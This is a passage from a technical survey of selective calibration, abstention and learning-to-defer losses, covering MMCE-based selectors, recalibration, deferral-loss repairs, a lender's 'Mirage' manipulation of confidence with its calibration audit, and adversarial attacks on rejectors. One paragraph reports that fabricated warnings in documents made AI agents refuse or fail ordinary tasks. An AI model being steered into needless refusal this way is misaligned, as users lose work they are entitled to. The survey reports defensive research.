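The selector needs a training loss that measures calibration, and binned ECE is a poor candidate. When training nudges a score across the boundary between two bins, the ECE can jump, so it gives no reliable direction for improvement. Kumar, Sarawagi and colleagues (2018), in *Trainable Calibration Measures For Neural Networks From Kernel Mean Embeddings*, replaced the bins with comparisons between pairs of answers. For each answer with confidence r, let the residual e be 1 − r if the answer is right and −r if it is wrong. Their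 maximum mean calibration error (MMCE) for m answers is given by

MMCE² = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ eᵢ eⱼ k(rᵢ, rⱼ)

The kernel k measures how similar two confidence scores are. Kumar and colleagues used exp(−|rᵢ − rⱼ| / 0.4), which is 1 for equal scores and about 0.78 for scores 0.1 apart.

If a model gives 100 answers, each with a confidence of 0.8, and 80 are right, the residuals are +0.2 eighty times and −0.8 twenty times. They add up to zero, so the MMCE is zero. If only 60 are right, the residuals add up to −20 and the MMCE is 0.2, equal to the gap between confidence and accuracy. Given unlimited data, the MMCE is zero only for a calibrated model. A small change in any score changes the MMCE only slightly, so standard training methods can reduce it. Kumar and colleagues added it to the usual training loss of a neural network.

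Fisch and colleagues train only the selector, so the scores stay fixed and cannot cross bin boundaries during training. The kernel still spares them an arbitrary choice of bins. Their selector gives each case a weight g between 0 and 1, and they multiply each pair's contribution by both weights, so a pair drops out if the selector rejects either case. They also square the residuals:

loss = √( (λ₁/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ eᵢ² eⱼ² gᵢ gⱼ k(rᵢ, rⱼ) ) − (λ₂/m) Σᵢ log gᵢ

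The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two terms. Without the second term, the selector could bring the loss to zero by rejecting everything. The logarithm heavily penalizes near-total rejection. Before it is multiplied by λ₂, the penalty is about 0.1 for a weight of 0.9 and 4.6 for a weight of 0.01.

After training, the designer sets a cut-off on the weights that gives the target coverage on a separate sample, which needs no labels. If the sample has 5,000 cases, the chance that the true coverage is more than two percentage points below the target is less than 2%.

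Once the residuals are squared, positive and negative ones no longer cancel. The 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 are right, have an average squared residual of 0.16 despite being perfectly calibrated. Fisch and colleagues prove that their squared version is an upper bound on a true selective form of MMCE, so a loss of zero would guarantee calibration. But the loss can reach zero only if every accepted probability is 0 or 1 and matches the outcome.

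Short of that point, the loss can lead the selector to keep the wrong cases. Answers given with 50% confidence that are right half the time have an average squared residual of 0.25, while answers given with 95% confidence that are right only 80% of the time have one of 0.18. Other things being equal, the loss therefore favours dropping the calibrated answers over the overconfident ones, the reverse of what is needed in the two-group example. Some of the improvement in the experiments may come from keeping easier cases.

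### Simulated shifts

Familiar data contains few of the situations in which the model's probabilities go wrong, so Fisch and colleagues train the selector on images distorted by random chains of operations such as rotation, shearing and contrast changes. At each training step, they draw a batch of distortions, apply each one to a whole sample of images, and update the selector on the four samples with the highest selective calibration error.

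The selector receives the model's confidence, predicted label and full set of probabilities, along with four measures of how unusual the image is compared with the training data, but not the image itself. It has to learn which combinations of these inputs go with unreliable scores. Even without distortions, training on this loss moderately reduced the calibration error on corrupted images. Adding the distortions helped significantly more, while concentrating on the worst samples made only a small difference.

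### Corrupted images and lung scans

The main tests used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images with corruptions, such as noise, blur and weather effects, that the selector was not trained on. Both base models had already been temperature-scaled on clean images. Fisch and colleagues measured the calibration error on the accepted images at every coverage level from 5% upwards and summarised each method by the area under the resulting curve. They repeated each experiment 25 times, with five trained selectors and five resampled test sets.

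Across the tasks, the trained selector reduced this area by 18–25% compared with common alternatives such as keeping the most confident cases. It also did better than any of the unusualness measures used alone. Two of those measures sometimes left the accepted cases worse calibrated than the full set. Keeping the most confident cases also favours easy ones, so the selector's advantage over that rule at equal coverage is evidence that it does more than pick easy cases.

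In the medical experiment, Fisch and colleagues used a model that estimates a patient's risk of lung cancer within six years, based on a CT scan. They trained the selector on 6,282 scans from a screening trial at 33 hospitals and simulated a shift by changing how often each hospital's scans appeared in the sample. They tested the system on 1,337 scans from Massachusetts General Hospital, whose patients and scan types were more varied. The trained selector again had the lowest calibration error, though the results varied more than they did for the photographs.

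The two rules also rejected different patients. The confidence rule mostly accepted people with a predicted risk near zero. At 90% coverage, it rejected disproportionately many patients who later developed cancer, so the model gave no estimate for many of the people who most needed one. The trained selector rejected relatively fewer of these patients, and the people it accepted covered more of the full range of predicted risk.

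The hospital's records limit what we can conclude from the lung result. Some patients had less than six years of follow-up, and the researchers counted anyone without a recorded diagnosis as free of cancer. Any missed cancers would make accurate risk estimates look too high.

Later researchers have reused both the method and the test. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) trains a selector with the selective form of MMCE and includes a score for how far an input lies from the training data. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) tests a measure of the model's lack of knowledge by removing the cases with the highest values, which should lower the ECE of the rest if the measure works. Because ECE is computed in bins, this test can miss errors that cancel within a bin.

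### Fitting the selector and the correction together

*Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* (Zollo et al., 2024) combines the selector with ordinary recalibration. A correction such as temperature scaling has only one parameter, which may be too few to fit a varied set of images. If the selector removes the images that don't fit, the same correction can work well on the rest.

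The choice of which inputs to answer and the choice of how to recalibrate affect each other. Suppose a two-label model gives scores of 0.90 and 0.99 equally often on images from each of two scanners, and the designer can keep only one scanner's images. On scanner A's images, these answers are right 75% and 91% of the time. On scanner B's, they are right 85% of the time at either score. Before recalibration, scanner B looks better, with an average gap between score and accuracy of 0.095, against 0.116 for scanner A. But a temperature of 2 turns 0.90 into 0.75 and 0.99 into 0.91, which matches scanner A's accuracy. No temperature turns both scores into 0.85, and the best one leaves an average gap of about 0.06 on scanner B. Selecting first and recalibrating afterwards therefore leads to the wrong scanner, while recalibrating everything without selection leaves a gap of about 0.03. Making both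 choices together leads to scanner A and a gap of zero. Zollo and colleagues prove a similar advantage for joint fitting in a simplified model of the data.

They train the selector and the recalibration map on one loss. For each case, they compute a penalty from the recalibrated score and multiply it by the selector's weight. They then divide the average weighted penalty by the average weight, so that rejecting more cases does not automatically lower the loss. A second term keeps coverage near the target. They tried three penalties, including the selective form of MMCE. The one they propose is cross-entropy on the top answer, which is −log r if the answer is right and −log(1 − r) if it is wrong, where r is the confidence.

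The tests used tissue slides, microscope images of cells, ImageNet photographs and corrupted CIFAR-100 images. The classifier for the CIFAR-100 images was CLIP, which can label images from text descriptions without training on the categories it is labelling ("zero-shot" classification). Fitting selection and recalibration together gave lower calibration error than using either alone.

But cross-entropy also favours easy cases. A patient with a correctly stated cancer risk of 30% adds an average penalty of 0.61, compared with 0.10 for one with a correctly stated risk of 2%. Recalibration cannot reduce either penalty, so a selector that has to drop one of these patients will tend to drop the one with the 30% risk. This protects accuracy on the accepted cases, but it brings back the problem that led Fisch and colleagues to selective calibration.

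### When selection makes calibration worse

Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, found the opposite effect in a Microsoft advertising system whose model estimates the probability that an ad is relevant to a search. Across all candidate ads, the ECE was 0.016 in one region and 0.019 in another. After filters removed some of the candidates before an auction, the same model's ECE on the remaining ads was 0.078 and 0.081.

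A calibrated score stays calibrated after selection if, among cases with the same score, selection is unrelated to the outcome. A cut-off on the score always meets this condition, but a filter that uses other information may not. For example, the machine that scores every envelope at 0.70 is calibrated on an equal mix of typed and handwritten mail. If a filter removes the typed envelopes, the score is 0.20 too high for the handwritten ones that remain. Fisch and colleagues' selector also uses information beyond the score, but it does so to remove cases that spoil the calibration.

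Somani and colleagues fitted a new correction to about 500,000 labelled ads that had passed the filters. In a 20-day randomised trial, it reduced the ECE before the auction to 0.031 and 0.023. Correcting the model's scores before the filters would not have worked, because the filters caused almost all the error. The correction needs refitting whenever the filters change.

### Easy groups and rejected cases

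A selector can achieve low calibration error by rejecting most of a difficult group, such as patients scanned on an old machine, while overall coverage stays at its target. It can also keep two groups whose calibration errors cancel out, like the typed and handwritten envelopes. Fisch and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for differences between subgroups, and Zollo and colleagues warn about disparities between groups. Reporting coverage and calibration separately for each group would reveal both problems.

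Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, show that average calibration error can be a misleading guide to how well a model performs when it abstains. They studied models that predict 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from health records and chest X-rays, and had them abstain on the most uncertain predictions. Their main model had an AUROC, which measures how well predicted risks separate patients with a condition from those without, of 0.739 on all cases. With abstention, the AUROC averaged 0.705 across coverage levels, so dropping uncertain cases made performance worse on average. Temperature scaling slightly lowered the average calibration error but did not change this average AUROC. Giving rare positive cases more weight in training raised the average AUROC to 0.764, even though the average calibration error more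 than doubled.

Lechuga López and colleagues blame miscalibration that differs between patients with and without a condition, but their measure of it is questionable. If a model gives everyone a 10% risk and 10% of patients have the condition, the model is perfectly calibrated. Yet among the patients who have the condition, it is 90% confident in "no" and always wrong. A large gap between confidence and accuracy in this group can therefore reflect a hard prediction problem instead of bad probabilities. For a rare condition, the most uncertain predictions are also usually the ones with the highest predicted risk, so abstaining on them removes many of the patients who have the condition, as happened with the lung scans.

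Fisch and colleagues suggest that on rejected cases the model can still give its answer and withhold only its confidence. If a person is available, the model's probability on accepted cases is reliable enough to compare with the person's, so a case accepted at 50% should go to a clerk who is right 80% of the time. Rejected cases don't allow this comparison, and deferring them automatically can do harm. In the two-group example, it would move the 0.95 case from a model that is always right to a clerk who sometimes errs. A system with this kind of selector therefore still needs a rejector to decide who answers.

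A person who receives the rejected cases would also benefit from knowing how often the model is right on them. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) trained a confidence score on whether two separately generated answers to the same question agreed, without access to the correct answers. They tested it with nine language models on mathematics and question-answering tasks, varying the abstention rate from 5% to 90% and comparing average confidence with accuracy separately for accepted and rejected answers. In both sets, the score matched accuracy much more closely than the models' token probabilities or the confidence they stated in words.

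## Checking calibration to detect deliberate misuse of abstention

A dishonest operator could use abstention to hide discrimination. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid a certain group of applicants. Openly rejecting them could bring discrimination charges, so the lender alters its model to give them low confidence scores. The system then labels their applications "uncertain" and sends them to a slow, demanding review, which discourages many applicants while regulators see few outright rejections.

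A regulator who compared abstention rates would notice that the model abstains more often on this group's applications. The lender could reply that these applications are harder to judge, which is sometimes true. Rabanser and colleagues propose testing this claim by checking the model's calibration.

### Lowering confidence without lowering accuracy

A classifier answers with its most probable label, so with two labels it answers "will repay" whether that label's probability is 0.55 or 0.95. Rabanser and colleagues exploit this in a training method they call Mirage. The model trains as usual except on a chosen group, where training pushes the probabilities towards an almost even split, with the correct label slightly more probable. The answers for that group stay the same, but the confidence falls below the cut-off for abstaining.

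Accuracy tests miss this misuse because they compare predicted labels with true ones and ignore confidence. The misuse stays hidden from them only if the correct label keeps a small lead in probability over the others. When the researchers removed that lead in an image experiment, accuracy on the affected images fell from 92% to 6%, which an accuracy test on those images would detect.

They also proved that any standard feed-forward network can be altered so that its outputs change only for inputs within a chosen range. A lender therefore can't clear itself by proving that a score came from its model, because the model itself may have been altered to produce falsely low confidence scores.

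### How the false doubt shows up

Suppose an auditor has 10,000 past loan applications with known outcomes, and the lender's model abstains when its confidence is below 0.80. The model gives 100 applications from one group a confidence of 0.55, but its preferred answer is correct for 95 of them. Its accuracy is 0.40 higher than its confidence; if the low confidence reflected real uncertainty, only about 55 would be correct. With a calibrated confidence of 0.95, the model would answer all 100 instead of abstaining.

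The manipulation is harder to detect if the auditor doesn't know which group to examine. Suppose another 300 applications also get a score of 0.55, and the model is right on 165 of them, which matches the score. The bin now holds 400 applications with an accuracy of 65%, so the gap shrinks from 0.40 in the group to 0.10 in the bin. Averaged over all 10,000 applications, this bin adds only 0.004 to the ECE.

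Recalibrating the scores would not repair this model. A score of 0.55 should become 0.95 for the first 100 applications and stay at 0.55 for the other 300, and no correction based on the score alone can do both. In the thesis that includes this work, Rabanser also argues that calibration alone cannot fix a poor ranking. This is compatible with the audit, which uses calibration only to detect the problem.

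### Auditing a model without seeing it

A lender may refuse to hand over its model, and a dishonest one could report invented scores. Rabanser and colleagues address both problems with zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic methods that let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

The lender first commits cryptographically to one model, which prevents it from switching models during the audit. For each case in a reference dataset, it proves that the confidence score came from the committed model. It then proves that the cases are in the right bins and that accuracy and average confidence differ by less than a public tolerance in every bin. The auditor learns only whether the model passed. A lender could still pass with one model and use another on real applicants, so its everyday decisions would need proofs tied to the same commitment.

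The time and communication needed for the proof depend heavily on the size of the model. For a small network that predicts loan repayment, the proof took 0.42 seconds and 2.79 megabytes of communication per case on a laptop. At that rate, checking the 9,000 reference cases would take about an hour and 25 gigabytes. For a 50-layer network that estimates age from photographs, the reported figures were 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes per image, or about 18 days and 6 terabytes for 4,741 images.

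### Results on images and personal records

Rabanser and colleagues tested Mirage on one artificial dataset and four real ones. They first trained an ordinary model and temperature-scaled it, then lowered its confidence for one group:

- In CIFAR-100, where the network sorted photographs into 20 broad categories, the group was willow trees.
- In UTKFace, where it estimated people's ages from their faces, the group was white men.
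- In Credit, where it predicted loan repayment, the group was people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan.
- In Adult, where it predicted whether someone earns more than $50,000, the group was married people in professional jobs.

| Dataset | Group's share of cases | Accuracy on group, before and after | ECE, before and after | Gap in the affected bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
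| CIFAR-100 | 1.0% | 92.0%, 92.2% | 0.066, 0.182 | 0.58 |
| UTKFace | 22.9% | 61.7%, 61.8% | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.33 |
| Credit | 2.2% | 93.6%, 93.7% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.11 |
| Adult | 8.4% | 76.3%, 76.3% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.09 |

Accuracy hardly changed in the affected groups or overall, but the affected bins had clear gaps. Other cases probably diluted the gap in Credit, as in the loan example. Training there aimed for 0.60 confidence on a group the model gets right 94% of the time, so the gap for that group alone would be about 0.34.

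Most of the rise in ECE for CIFAR-100 must come from images other than willows. Willows make up 1% of the images, so changing their scores could move the ECE by at most 0.02, but it rose by 0.116. The retraining seems to have disturbed the model's confidence on the other images. A manipulation that affected only the willows would barely change the ECE, so the gap in individual bins is better evidence of manipulation.

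Lowering confidence less makes the manipulation harder to detect but also less useful to the operator. In the mildest version tested on UTKFace, the gap in the affected bin fell from 0.33 to 0.09. But the confidence scores of white men and everyone else then overlapped by 91%, up from 11%, so a cut-off could no longer single out white men.

### Choosing a tolerance and reference data

An auditor has to decide how much miscalibration to allow. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an ECE tolerance of 0.01 to 0.03 might be realistic, but a single limit can work badly. In their own results, a limit of 0.03 would fail the honest versions of both image models, which have ECEs of 0.066 and 0.067, and pass the manipulated versions of the Credit and Adult models, which have ECEs of 0.029 and 0.023.

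Applying the same limit to every bin, as the cryptographic protocol does, would catch the two manipulated models. It would also fail the unmanipulated image models, since an average gap of 0.066 means that at least one bin is off by that much. Small bins can also fail by chance. In a bin of 20 cases with a perfectly calibrated confidence of 0.55, measured accuracy will typically be off by about 11 percentage points. The researchers advise auditors to measure the usual calibration error on representative data first and to allow for sampling noise.

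A failed audit doesn't prove bad intent, because a model can also be underconfident for other reasons, such as label smoothing during training. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat failure as a reason to investigate further. Even if the underconfidence is unintentional, the lender is still abstaining on applicants its model could have assessed.

Passing the audit also doesn't prove honesty, because the audit can find miscalibration only in the kinds of cases that the reference data contain. As the researchers removed more of the affected group from the reference data, the manipulation became much harder to detect on every dataset. When they removed the whole group, the audit found only slight underconfidence, probably in similar cases just outside the group.

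Such gaps in the data are likely in lending, because only people who received a loan can have a repayment record. If a lender has turned a group away for years, there may be few outcomes to check. It would cost less for the lender to supply the reference data, but the auditor would then have to trust the lender to choose representative cases. If the auditor collects the data, the lender can't tamper with them to make the test easier.

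### Altered inputs that send cases to the wrong place

Outsiders can also interfere with abstention by altering the inputs, possibly to overwhelm the people who handle deferred cases. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that help with industrial maintenance. Its design limits how often the agent abstains on average on normal data, but the limit does not apply under attack. Altered sensor readings forced the agent to abstain on 96.1% of queries, leaving human planners with almost all the work, though such a surge is easy to notice.

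False warnings in documents can have a similar effect. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) tested AI agents on 51 pairs of tasks that were identical except for a fabricated warning in one version. In 9.8% of pairs, Gemini 3 Flash completed the clean version but failed the one with the warning. Instructions to put caution first raised this to 86.3%. Compared with those instructions, telling agents to check warnings against trusted records raised completion on a subset of 15 document tasks from 13% to 100% for Gemini and from 33% to 73% for GPT-5.4. Xiao does not guarantee that the check works in general, and it fails if someone has also altered the trusted records.

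A subtler change can send a case to the wrong decision-maker. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, studied systems in which the classifier and experts are fixed and only the rejector learns. Small changes to CIFAR-100 images made the rejector choose badly, and accuracy fell from 72.8% to 17.2%. Changes designed to send images to a weak expert lowered accuracy to 13.4%. The researchers point out that an expert paid per case could profit from such referrals. Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, found the same weakness when the classifier and rejector learn together.

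Both studies propose training the system to make stable choices when inputs change slightly. The table compares accuracy on normal images with accuracy on images altered to do as much damage as possible:

| Task | Standard training: normal | Altered | Protective training: normal | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, rejector trained separately | 72.8% | 17.2% | 67.0% | 49.8% |
| CIFAR-10, trained together | 82.7% | 27.5% | 75.6% | 52.0% |
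| DermaMNIST (skin images), trained together | 83.4% | 30.8% | 81.8% | 71.1% |

The protection lowered accuracy on normal images by 1.6 to 7.1 percentage points. The experts in these tests were simulations or other neural networks, so the results don't show how a person would respond to an altered image.

Both methods come with a proof that the training loss is consistent with a worst-case measure of error that the researchers define. The proof does not guarantee that a particular trained system will withstand an attack, and the protected CIFAR-100 system still lost 17 points. In practice, the researchers also minimise a smoother upper bound on the loss that the proof covers.

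*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) offers a guarantee about calibration, rather than deferral, for a specific model and dataset. Emde and colleagues first showed that small changes to ImageNet photographs could raise a classifier's calibration error from 3.7% to 47.2% without changing any of its answers. Their defence builds on existing methods that certify, for each image, that no change up to a given size can alter the label or move the confidence outside a known range.

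Emde and colleagues use those ranges to calculate the worst possible Brier score, which here is the average squared difference between confidence and correctness (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If a correct answer has a confidence of 0.90 and a certified range of 0.70 to 0.95, its squared error is 0.01 and cannot exceed 0.09. The worst possible ECE is harder to find because scores can move between bins. They could only approximate it, so their strict guarantee covers only the Brier score.

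## A deferral loss that produced probabilities above one, and its repairs

One widely used loss for learning to defer could produce estimates above 100% for the person's chance of being right, even though a proof showed that it leads to the right decisions. Between 2022 and 2026, researchers found the cause, proposed repairs, and then found problems in some of them.

### Deferral as an extra label

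The loss comes from Mozannar and Sontag, who treat deferral as one more label. For a task with K labels, the network produces K + 1 raw scores, and the softmax function turns these into positive shares that add up to one. Write q_k for the share of label k and d for the share of deferral. If the true label is y, the loss on a training case is

loss = −log q_y − [person right] × log d

The bracket is 1 if the person labelled this case correctly and 0 otherwise.

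The first term is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which falls as q_y, the true label's share, rises. The second term applies only when the person was right, and it falls as d rises. When the person was wrong, training therefore raises q_y and lowers every other share, including d. When the person was right, the loss is lowest when q_y and d are both one half. In use, the system defers if d is at least as large as every label's share. Adapting an existing network takes only one extra output and a new loss.

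To see why the loss is consistent, consider many cases that look identical to the model. Suppose label k is correct with probability p_k and the person is right with probability h. The average loss is then

−Σ p_k log q_k − h log d

The weights in this sum add up to 1 + h, and the sum is smallest when the shares are proportional to the weights:

q_k = p_k / (1 + h) and d = h / (1 + h)

All the shares have the same denominator, so d is the largest exactly when h is larger than every p_k, which is the condition for deferring. For example, if three labels have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the person is right 80% of the time, the ideal shares are 0.39, 0.11 and 0.06 for the labels and 0.44 for deferral.

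### Estimates above 100%

Anyone who wants to know how reliable the person is has to undo that division. Solving for h gives

h = d / (1 − d)

which turns 0.444 back into 0.8. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, pointed out that nothing keeps this estimate below one. Since nobody is right more than 100% of the time, the ideal d never exceeds one half, but a softmax output can be anything between 0 and 1. If d is 0.6, the person's estimated accuracy is 1.5, and if d is 0.9, it is 9.

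Verma and Nalisnick illustrate the problem with two labels, a person who is always right and a classifier that can do no better than a coin toss. The ideal output is (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), where the last entry is for deferring. They suspect that trained networks often output something closer to (0.01, 0.01, 0.98), since deferring is clearly the better choice. Both outputs lead to deferral, but the second implies that the person's accuracy is 49, when the maximum is 1.

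The formula magnifies small errors in d about fourfold when d is near one half. A d of 0.48 gives an estimate of 0.92, and a d of 0.52 gives 1.08.

Verma and Nalisnick tested the original loss on CIFAR-10 with a simulated person who was right 75% of the time on five categories and 20% of the time on the other five. The estimated probability that the person was right was above one for 39.4% of the test images. Clipping those values to one gave an ECE of 7.58%, compared with 3.01% for their proposed alternative. The 39.4% and 7.58% don't quite fit together, because the clipped estimates were at least 25 percentage points too high, and that error on 39.4% of the images would alone make the ECE nearly 10%. The two figures may come from different training runs. In a second test, with a person who was always right on seven categories and guessed on the other three, the ECE was 3.32% for the original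 loss and 1.68% for the alternative.

Using d itself as the estimate does not solve the problem, because it gave an ECE of 37% in the second test. For a person who is always right, the ideal d is 0.5, so the estimate was about 50 percentage points too low on 70% of the images.

### The one-vs-all loss

Verma and Nalisnick knew of no general way to recalibrate these estimates after training, so they changed the loss. Their one-vs-all version turns each of the K + 1 scores into a separate probability between 0 and 1. Write u_k for the probability of label k and u for the probability that the person is right. The loss is

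−log u_y − Σ log(1 − u_k) − log u if the person was right

−log u_y − Σ log(1 − u_k) − log(1 − u) if the person was wrong

where the sum runs over the wrong labels. Each output answers its own yes-or-no question, such as "is this a cat?" or "will the person be right?" The best value of u is therefore h itself, with no division to undo, and the best value of each u_k is p_k. The system still defers when u is the largest, so this loss is consistent too. For the perfect person and useless classifier, the ideal output is (0.5, 0.5, 1).

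The disadvantage is that the label probabilities no longer have to add up to one. A network might give 0.8 to "cat" and 0.7 to "dog". Verma and Nalisnick therefore use only the top label's probability. They also warn that one-vs-all classifiers may do worse when data are scarce or some classes are very rare.

They also tested both losses on about 10,000 images of skin lesions. A second neural network, which also received patient details such as age, served as the expert and was right 74% of the time. The model trained with the original loss wrongly predicted a near-zero risk of expert error for many images. The distance between the predicted and true distributions of that risk was 26.7 for the original loss and 8.0 for one-vs-all. On skin lesions, galaxy images and hate speech, the one-vs-all system was about as accurate as the best competing method or better.

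### Symmetry as the cause

Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, argue that the problem comes from the loss's symmetry rather than from softmax, even though replacing softmax solved it. The 2020 loss treats deferral exactly like a label, so swapping the scores of deferral and "cat" swaps their roles. A label's share can correctly take any value up to one, because the label may be certain and the person always wrong. A symmetric loss must then allow deferral's share, d, the same range, although no possible human accuracy corresponds to a d above one half.

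Cao and colleagues prove that this problem affects every loss that applies a consistent, symmetric multi-class loss to the K + 1 options, provided that probabilities can be recovered from it. The recovered estimate of the person's accuracy has no upper limit. Any bounded version must agree with the unbounded estimate wherever that estimate is valid, so it can change only the invalid values. Clipping, for example, turns both 1.08 and 9 into 1, when the right value might be 0.75, and leaves overestimates below one unchanged.

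The theorem also covers a symmetric form of one-vs-all. When the person is right, this form adds a second complete set of yes-or-no terms with "defer" as the right answer, which would push down the score of the true label. The theorem does not cover Verma and Nalisnick's version, because that version changes only the deferral term when the person is right.

Cao and colleagues then built an asymmetric softmax. For the labels, they use an ordinary softmax that leaves out deferral. For the person, they divide the exponential of the deferral score by a total that leaves out the top label:

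estimated human accuracy = D / (D + R)

Here D is the exponential of the deferral score and R is the sum of the exponentials of the scores for all labels except the top one. The top label's probability is T / (T + R), where T is the exponential of its score. The two formulas have the same form, so the person's estimated accuracy is higher than the top label's probability exactly when the deferral score is higher than the top label's score. If the exponentials are 6, 3 and 1 for three labels and 16 for deferral, the top label has a probability of 0.6 and the person has an estimated accuracy of 16/20, or 0.8. The original formula would give the person an estimated accuracy of 1.6 from the same scores.

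The training loss adds cross-entropy on the labels to a yes-or-no loss on whether the person was right. It is consistent, and its ideal outputs are the true probabilities. Cao and colleagues compared four losses and clipped any estimates above one. The CIFAR-100 results below are for a simulated person who was right 75% of the time on 60 of the 100 categories. The other two datasets use experts derived from human annotations. All ECE values are for the estimates of the person's accuracy.

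| Loss | CIFAR-100: team error | Coverage | ECE | Hate speech: ECE | Noisy photographs: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original softmax | 24.1% | 60.3% | 18.7% | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| Symmetric one-vs-all | 25.3% | 69.1% | 7.5% | 1.8% | 11.7% |
| Verma and Nalisnick's one-vs-all | 22.8% | 79.8% | 6.1% | 1.7% | 11.6% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 22.5% | 92.6% | 5.6% | 1.5% | 8.1% |

The asymmetric softmax had the lowest calibration error on all three tasks, but the table only partly supports symmetry as the explanation. On hate speech and the noisy photographs, the two one-vs-all losses were almost equally well calibrated, although only one of them is symmetric. The theorem shows that a symmetric loss permits impossible values, but not how often a trained network will produce them.

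On CIFAR-100, the system trained with the original loss deferred 40% of images, while the one trained with the asymmetric softmax deferred 7% and had a slightly lower team error. When the person could take at most 10% of the images, the team error was 42.3% with the original loss and 22.5% with the asymmetric softmax. The original system's classifier was evidently weak on images that the system would have deferred without this limit.

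### Several experts

Many organisations can choose among several people. Researchers in this area call these people experts, and use the same word for simulations or other neural networks in that role. Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2023), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, extended the original and one-vs-all losses by giving each expert a deferral output. In the softmax version, the estimated accuracy of expert j is that expert's share divided by the total share of the labels, so an error in one expert's share affects the estimates for all of them.

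Suppose two experts are right 80% and 50% of the time. Their ideal shares are 0.35 and 0.22, which leaves 0.43 for the labels. If training makes the first expert's share 0.05 too large and the labels' share 0.05 too small, the first expert's estimated accuracy rises from 0.80 to 1.03. The second expert's estimated accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.56, although that expert's share has not changed.

Verma and colleagues found this effect in a simulation with four experts, one of whom always guessed. As the other three improved, the softmax system's calibration error for the guesser rose almost in step, while the one-vs-all estimate stayed accurate. In another simulation, with 4 to 20 copies of one expert, the average ECE was about 4.5% for softmax and 2% for one-vs-all. Better calibration didn't always mean better decisions, since the softmax system was the more accurate of the two with 20 experts.

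Adding experts can also harm the classifier. Under the softmax loss, the labels' combined share is 1 / (1 + the sum of the experts' accuracies). With 20 experts who are each right 80% of the time, that share is only 1/17. Two labels with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would then have shares of 0.035 and 0.024, which are hard to tell apart with limited data. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ImageNet with simulated specialists in dog breeds. The team's error rose when the number of specialists went from 4 to 20, although the extra specialists should have helped. It rose from 42.7% to 48.0% with softmax and from 45.8% to 66.6% with one-vs-all.

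The better-calibrated loss therefore degraded more. Shrinking shares can't fully explain this, because one-vs-all outputs don't have to sum to a fixed total. A more likely reason is that the outputs depend on the same internal layers, and each added expert gives those layers another training term to fit.

Liu and colleagues' remedy, PiCCE, credits only one expert per case, the one with the highest current score among those who were right. With PiCCE, the error stayed close to 42% for both losses however many specialists they added. Under a condition on how the experts' abilities overlap, PiCCE is consistent and recovers the best expert's accuracy, but not the other experts'.

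Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, point out that PiCCE lowers the scores of the other correct experts, so an early leader can shut out a rare specialist. They also found a weakness in the asymmetric softmax. The label scores appear in every expert's estimate, so learning about the experts disturbs the classifier. They instead use an ordinary softmax for the labels and a separate yes-or-no output for each expert, and average the expert terms so that a larger pool does not dominate training. The table shows team accuracy on CIFAR-10, first with simulated experts whose skills largely overlap and then with real annotators:

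| Loss | 8 simulated experts | 32 simulated experts | 20 human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original softmax | 81.5% | 71.2% | 95.6% |
| One-vs-all | 90.1% | 88.0% | 96.0% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0% | 78.3% | 95.3% |
| PiCCE | 85.8% | 85.9% | 95.6% |
| Separate outputs | 91.8% | 91.9% | 96.2% |
| Classifier alone | 91.0% | 90.8% | 88.9% |

With simulated experts, only the separate outputs did better than the classifier alone. With human annotators, every loss in the table easily beat the classifier alone, and the differences between losses were small. Part of the reason may be that Montreuil and colleagues trained only the final layer in that test, which limited how much the losses could damage the classifier.

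If the labels and experts have separate networks, this last loss splits into two unrelated training problems. The result resembles the separate training that Mozannar and Sontag set out to improve on because a classifier trained alone cannot adapt to the person.

### Consistency for limited models

The consistency proofs for the original and one-vs-all losses assume a model flexible enough to represent any rule. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) gives a counterexample for more limited models. Its data fall into four regions, and the person is always right in one and unreliable in the other three. One of the available models would make no errors together with the person, but minimising the 2020 loss selects one that does make errors.

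The reason is that the 2020 loss can be high even for a perfect decision. Suppose the person is right and the system defers with d at 0.98 and q_y at 0.01. The outcome is correct, but the loss is 4.6, whereas an even split between the two would give 1.4. A limited model may have to accept errors elsewhere to bring such losses down. The paper's alternative is

loss = −2 log(q_y + [person right] × d)

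If the person is right, this loss is zero whenever q_y and d add up to one, so the split between them no longer matters. The paper left open whether the new loss is also consistent in the ordinary sense. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) proved that it is in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, which also describes a wider family of losses with similar guarantees. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) extended the approach to several experts.

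This loss leads to the right decision, but it may be impossible to recover the person's accuracy from the resulting output. If a label is certain, setting q_y to one makes the loss zero, so d is zero whether the person is right 10% or 90% of the time.

### Adding deferral to a finished model

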